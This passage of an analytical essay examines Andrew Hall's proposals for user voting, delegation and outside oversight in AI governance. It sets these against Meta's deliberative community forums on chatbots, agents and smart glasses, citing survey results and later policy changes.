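Delegation matters a great deal to Hall's plan because he doesn't expect most users to study every proposal. He and Sho Miyazaki studied how it works in 18 DAOs on Ethereum, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals from 2021 to 2023. These DAOs used a form of liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust.

The results, which Hall summarised in a16z crypto's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, are not very encouraging. Token holders delegated only about 17 percent of voting power, and the average delegate voted on 33 percent of proposals. Holders who delegated tended to be those who already voted often, so delegation did little to bring in inactive holders. But delegates who voted more attracted more tokens, which suggests that holders chose them with some care. Participation also rose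 substantially when a DAO built a website where holders could compare delegates. Hall recommends such sites, along with rewards for delegates who vote regularly and possibly penalties for those who don't.

Votes also tended to concentrate among a few popular delegates. Hall plays this down because even the largest usually held a small fraction of all tokens, but a delegate's influence depends on their share of the tokens used to vote. If holders and delegates use only 10 percent of tokens to vote, a delegate with 2 percent of the total casts a fifth of the votes. In *Blockchain Governance*, Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024) studied four large DAOs and found that a small number of active voters could have changed the result in most votes.

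Concentration would matter less if holders watched their delegates closely. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, found some evidence of this in MakerDAO, one of the oldest DAOs, where holders gave more votes to delegates who acted in their interest. But those holders had money in the project, and someone with a few chatbot credits has much less reason to check how an expert voted on slurs.

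### Who would hold the power

Under the usual rule of one token, one vote, people with more tokens have more voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) describes this rule as "plutocratic". If computing credits carried votes, a firm that bought 1,001 could outvote 100 people with ten each. Hall's reward for regular participation would widen the gap over time, since active voters would earn more votes. His finding that Optimism's airdrop had the largest effect on small holders only partly answers this problem, because small holders could still lose even if they all voted.

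Hall's own guide, *Governance FAQs*, contains a better answer, but it counts against tokens. Hall distinguishes business decisions from civic ones. In a business decision, everyone wants the project to succeed but may not know how to achieve that, so it can make sense to give more votes to large holders, who are likely to be the best informed. In a civic decision, people want different things, and a fair compromise requires one vote for each person. Decisions about central guardrails are clearly civic by this test. Hall leaves room for equal votes in VentureBeat, where he says the constitution would set out who has voting power "and in what proportion", but he doesn't say that the proportion should be equal.

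Even with equal votes, the electorate would consist of users who chose to take part. That gives up the main advantage of a lottery and brings back the danger of capture that Hall saw in Facebook's votes. Rewards might bring in a wider group, but free computing time appeals most to people who already use AI heavily. In the 2023 chatbot forum in the United States, chatbot users were much more permissive than non-users, so a vote among users would probably produce looser rules than the public as a whole would choose.

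Rewards may also attract people who don't inform themselves. Rohde, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Mannheim, modelled the reverse case, a fine for not voting. A small fine always led more people to inform themselves than voluntary voting did. A fine high enough to make everyone vote could lead fewer people to do so if voting was easy, and voting in an app would be very easy. Hall acknowledges in his guide that rewards can attract bots and people who click without thinking. Rewarding only those who vote with the majority doesn't work, according to his research, so he suggests paying people who have held tokens for some time or contributed in other ways. Those conditions would keep out many bots, but people could meet them without reading the proposal.

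Hall also had a professional connection to this kind of system. He advises the research team of a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies and published his guide and summaries of both studies on its website. His author's note in VentureBeat mentions only his Stanford post, although he writes in the article that he had worked with the technology industry for five years. These ties are relevant to judging his work, but he criticised Meta's forums while advising the company, and his figures on delegation are unfavourable to DAOs.

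### Ovadya's stronger assemblies

Ovadya shared Hall's main complaint, that the forums gave participants too little power. But he wanted to strengthen the assembly rather than replace it with a vote among users.

In the Belfer Center paper, he had described how this might work, using political advertisements on Facebook as his example. Facebook would give a fixed sum to an impartial organisation to run the assembly. All American users could volunteer, and perhaps also non-users affected by the issue, and a lottery would choose about 100 paid participants. They would spend several weekends hearing from experts and interested groups, could ask for additional witnesses, and would draft and amend the proposals themselves. Facebook would promise beforehand to carry out every recommendation that won more than, say, 70 percent of the vote, or to explain in detail why it had rejected any that won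 more than half, or both.

In the 2023 chatbot forum, between 78 and 88 percent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to use past conversations if people could see and delete the history. With both promises in place, Meta would have had to follow that recommendation. Support for making chatbots as human-like as possible, provided that users know, ended between 52 and 63 percent. Meta could have rejected that recommendation, but only with a public explanation.

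This design meets Hall's demand for binding power and keeps a balanced sample, without giving anyone extra votes for holding tokens. It doesn't meet his objection about expertise, because the assembly still dissolves afterward. The company can also still choose the question and decide never to hold another assembly. Hall's constitution is more ambitious here, since it would permanently transfer a whole category of decisions.

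Hall has not dismissed lotteries, and in 2024 he discussed them on an a16z crypto podcast that covered their possible uses in countries and crypto projects. A standing assembly with long, staggered terms and binding authority over central guardrails would give him most of what he asked for in VentureBeat. He and Ovadya still disagree about what makes people take a decision seriously. Hall relies on a personal stake, while Ovadya relies on time, pay and the knowledge that the result will count. Optimism's airdrop and Meta's forums can't settle the disagreement, because the airdrop study didn't measure the quality of decisions and the forums had no power to make decisions.

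## Later forums, their effects at Meta, and Hall's views since 2025

Meta kept holding forums after Hall's criticism but did not give them binding power. The topics shifted from chatbots to AI agents and smart glasses, which can act or record without a new instruction each time.

### The 2024 agents forum

In October 2024, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should interact with users and how much they should personalise what they do. The agenda had 19 proposals and was half as long as in 2023. Chang and colleagues treat the event as five independent deliberations and report a control group of 1,033 people.

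Participants supported agents that remember past conversations. But they wanted to actively choose this, and were less keen on agents that remember by default or ask only once, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. They were uneasy about agents that complete tasks without showing the user what they are doing. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region over a standard version.

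Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI". It mentions the demand for transparency and user controls but not the preference for an active choice. The omission matters because few people change default settings, as Ovadya had pointed out about social media.

Enthusiasm for AI grew in most of the countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share of participants who saw a positive impact from AI on their lives rose from 77 to 89 percent in Nigeria and from 76 to 88 percent in Turkey, but only from 63 to 64 percent in South Africa. These figures don't subtract the control group's change. Large majorities had used AI before the forum, even though many Indians and Nigerians had no internet access, which suggests that the samples leaned towards people who were already comfortable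 with AI.

### The two forums of November 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened the 2025 industry-wide forum for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. 503 people from India and the United States took part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of the outsiders who checked the briefing material for balance, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. That was an improvement on the report about the 2023 forum, which didn't name its advisory committee.

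According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to the risky uses if the agent had to get the user's final approval, for example before sending a bank transfer it had prepared. Participants also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

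Neither Meta nor Stanford gives percentages in these summaries, so it is hard to tell how much difference final approval made. Final approval may also work less well in daily use than in a survey. Participants in the 2023 chatbot forum came to oppose a reminder with every reply, and people who have to approve every step may soon do so without reading what they approve.

Before the forum, Meta wrote that the forum would have "input from researchers at the Hoover Institution" but didn't name them. Hall may have been one of them, since he was a senior fellow there and advised Meta, but neither Meta's summary of the results nor Stanford's announcement mentions him or Hoover.

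Meta and the Stanford lab held another forum that month, on wearable AI devices such as smart glasses. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives the sample as 300 Americans and 250 Indians, while Stanford's report on the American part gives 319 participants. One of the guiding questions was who should decide the rules for this technology, similar to the question Hall had been asking about AI. He was advising Meta's wearables business around that time, but neither Meta nor Stanford connects him with the forum.

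The table shows the percentage of the American participants who supported each answer after deliberation, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants rated each answer separately, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Who should decide how people use AI glasses? | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 67.9 | 49.4 | 83.5 |
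| The workplace or school | not asked | 80.4 | not asked |
| Governments | 38.9 | 36.0 | 15.2 |
| Companies | 23.9 | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 19.6 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 24.3 | 17.4 | 45.4 |

Indians were more favourable to government and slightly preferred it as the decision-maker in public places. Meta's summary mentions the support for individuals, workplaces and governments but omits the low support for companies. Meta is itself a company, and it receives the results and decides what to do with them, a role that most of these Americans might not have given it.

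Letting people decide for themselves is also an incomplete answer in public, because the glasses affect people other than the wearer. Participants worried about bystanders who don't want to be recorded, and support for having no rules in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. Many participants seem to have wanted wearers to follow shared norms, but they didn't settle who would step in when a wearer ignored those norms.

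### What Meta says it changed

The clearest example of a product change comes from the 2022 metaverse forum, which Meta says "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist to creators in Horizon, its virtual worlds. Mute assist detects speech automatically in public worlds, whereas the forum had concentrated on members-only spaces. Participants had become more willing to let the platform intervene, so the forum may have strengthened the general case for such a tool. But Meta does not say which result led to mute assist, or whether its staff had already planned it.

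In 2025 Meta also said the results of the 2023 chatbot forum had guided transparency features such as notifications to users, shaped its approach to chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. The notifications and the approach to memory fit what participants had wanted, but Meta might have given users control over memory anyway, since competitors also did. The neutral default is harder to trace to the results, since majorities in all four countries had supported human-like chatbots as long as users were informed.

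Meta is vaguer about the later forums. It calls the 2024 findings a "helpful perspective", says that its wearables teams receive briefings, and names no product change that came from the industry-wide forum. After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it acts on results, but Meta's page on the 2024 forum, updated in March 2026, still names no product change. Some effects may take longer to appear, as Meta says, but to show that a forum influenced a decision, the company would have to publish what it planned before the forum and what it changed afterward.

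Meta also says that the 2023 results can provide "lasting direction" because they concern basic values. But attitudes to AI can change quickly. Before deliberating, 50 percent of the American participants in 2023 saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38 percent in the 2025 wearables forum. The samples differed, but a drop of that size is a reason to ask people again before relying on an old result.

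### The January 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful content. None of the forums on Meta's list dealt with these changes.

The company did not consult its Oversight Board on the new standard for hateful content either. The Board is a body of outside experts, launched in 2020, that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts. Fortune (2025) reported that the Board's co-chair, Michael McConnell, said the revision "came as a surprise to us". The Board later said that Meta had announced the end of fact-checking "hastily" and departed from its regular procedure, according to TheWrap. In May 2025, Meta nevertheless wrote in *Governance Innovation* that decisions affecting free expression "shouldn't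 be made in isolation".

The new policy may not have gone against what users wanted. Participants in the 2022 climate pilots had preferred informing people to suppressing posts, and Community Notes do inform people. But nobody had asked the participants whether users should replace professional fact-checkers. Because Meta decides when to hold a forum, it can consult the public on a chatbot's memory and still make a much more contentious decision alone.

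### Hall's objections and the later forums

Hall had objected that the forums were costly, lacked continuity and had no binding power, and that participants lacked a personal stake. The later forums made some progress on each of these problems except binding power.

Meta and Stanford haven't published what the forums cost. The samples shrank from 6,488 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, and the industry-wide forum allowed six companies to share the work. Meta is helping the Stanford lab study how AI could make deliberation easier to scale, such as by identifying themes during discussions. In the wearables forum, 57 percent of the American participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing material. Such tools could make a forum cheaper to run, but they don't reduce the cost of recruiting a representative sample, which was Hall's complaint.

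Participants still had little to gain or lose from the outcome. The Stanford lab planned calls to tell people from every forum since 2022 about the findings and Meta's response. If Meta can show them that their answers changed something, future participants may take the work more seriously. The calls add only a little continuity, since former participants make no further decisions. Stanford also planned another industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies, but its participants would be a new sample of the public and would have to start from the beginning.

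Stanford's announcement and Meta's summary of the industry-wide forum contain no promise to follow the results. Ovadya and others have proposed a framework called Democracy Levels, which rates how far an organisation has handed decisions to a democratic process. A company that decides alone is at the bottom of such a scale, one that asks the public for advice is a little higher, and one that commits to following the public's decisions is higher still. All of Meta's forums belong near the bottom because they are advisory, including the 2025 forum, which involved five more companies. Facebook's old votes offered users more power on paper, but the turnout rule meant that they never got it.

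The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han raise an objection that would apply even to binding forums. They argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on AI and democracy puts too much emphasis on deliberation and sortition and so asks the wrong questions. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which at its best is moderated enough to produce peace, more fairness and some good policies. He was criticising non-binding proposals connected with OpenAI, but the argument applies to Meta as well.

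A forum brings together strangers who go home when it ends. Unlike members of a union or a privacy group, they have no organisation that could campaign or call a boycott if Meta ignores them. The company's history supports Farrell and Han here, since the protests of 2009 made Facebook back down but the votes of 2012 had no effect.

Organised groups also have a weakness, since they may not speak for most people. A forum could help with this if, for example, a consumer group or regulator cited the low support among Americans for letting companies set the rules for AI glasses. People with some power over Meta would then have the forum's evidence, and its use would not depend on Meta alone.

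### Hall's turn to outside enforcement

Hall has been writing a book on how to give users more power over online platforms, and elites less. He told the Hoover Institution that it would draw on experiments he had taken part in with social media and crypto companies, though he didn't mention the Community Forums. Harvard University Press is to publish the book. Hoover gives its title as *A Constitution in the Sky*, but a16z crypto has also listed it as *A Democracy in the Sky*. In September 2026 Hall's Hoover biography still named only his 2019 book.

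In late 2025 Hall founded Free Systems, a research lab at Hoover and Stanford's business school with a newsletter of the same name. It releases new research every week because, in his view, AI companies change their products too fast for academic publishing. One of his projects tests whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. According to the Hoover Institution, Anthropic used it to train and evaluate a model.

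Much of his recent writing is about restraining AI companies from outside. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for its AI model Claude, describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Hall replied in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that the document was thoughtful but not a constitution, since Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. He compared the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant views did not bind his successors. Under the document, Claude is not supposed to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but Anthropic could train Claude to believe something else.

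As a first step, he proposed an outside board of five to seven members with access to Anthropic's safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay the release of a model by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If a company fears that such a board would put it behind its rivals, Hall suggested that it could promise to accept one once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept something equivalent.

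Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of a body that gets its power from a contract rather than government. The January 2025 overhaul showed a weakness in this model, because the Board could overrule Meta on a post but could not stop it from rewriting the rules. Hall wants the company to give up sole control over amendments as well. That would deal with the problem, but a company would have to agree to it, and in a later essay Hall concedes that companies' incentives to regulate themselves are often weak. Much would also depend on who chose the board's members.

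His proposal gives users much less power than his 2024 proposal, in which he wanted them to vote on central guardrails. This is partly because it addresses a different problem. Users can reasonably judge what satire a chatbot may write, but judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge and access to confidential tests. How much danger to accept is still a question of values, though, and Hall's board would leave it to a handful of people.

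Hall continued in the same direction in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal oversight. Hall had suggested this in April. In Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, he repeated four conditions for credible self-governance:

- Independent experts assess the companies.
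- Companies pay a price for staying out.
- Enough of them take part to prevent free-riding.
- Regulators, insurers or courts give the judgments force.

He acknowledged that Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download, made broad participation uncertain.

Hall does not apply these conditions to the industry-wide forum, but it would fail most of them. Outside experts checked the briefing material but not the companies, and any of the six could ignore the results without penalty. The format might still suit his idea of a conditional promise, though he has not proposed using it this way. The companies could agree beforehand to require final approval for payments if a large majority of participants supported it, so that none would be at a disadvantage to the other five.

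### AI delegates

In March 2026 Hall set out a more hopeful plan in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. For example, each citizen might have an AI delegate that follows city council meetings, files public comments and suggests how to vote. Hall disclosed in the piece that he received consulting income from Meta, which suggests his work for the company continued into 2026.

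Hall explained the appeal of a "digital twin" that shares a person's values to Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*. He argued that most people are too busy to watch their school board, so a small and fairly extreme minority can capture it. A digital twin could watch on their behalf. It takes the place of the human experts in his 2024 plan, and it would participate reliably, unlike many of the delegates in his study of DAOs.

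Hall's own experiments show that this is still far off. After he gave AI agents repetitive work, they began to express different political attitudes. When he used AI to recommend votes on shareholder proposals, small changes in the wording could reverse the advice. He also asked a group of agents to govern themselves, and they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. Ownership is also a problem because the company that runs an agent can change its behaviour, perhaps when the user wants to complain about that company. Hall would therefore start with low-stakes settings such as DAO votes and school board meetings.

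The forums suggest other difficulties that he doesn't discuss. In 2023, even people in the control group changed many of their answers about chatbots between the two surveys, so a delegate that had learned someone's views from the first survey would often have misrepresented that person by the second. It might also have missed what the person would have learned from talking to others.

The 2025 participants' wish for final approval also conflicts somewhat with Hall's plan. He writes that AI governance would lose its speed and scale if a human had to approve every decision, and that designers need to work out where human oversight is essential. People may be happy to let an agent follow school board meetings, a low-risk task, but voting on a law seems much closer to the medical and financial decisions that participants wanted to approve themselves.

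Hall suggests settling who writes the rules for such a system through a constitutional convention, where companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits on AI companies' power. He calls this a "deliberative process", but most participants would represent organised interests. In that respect it is closer to the politics Farrell and Han describe than to a Community Forum, though Hall doesn't make the comparison. His list of participants doesn't include members of the public chosen by lottery, though a convention could reserve seats for them.
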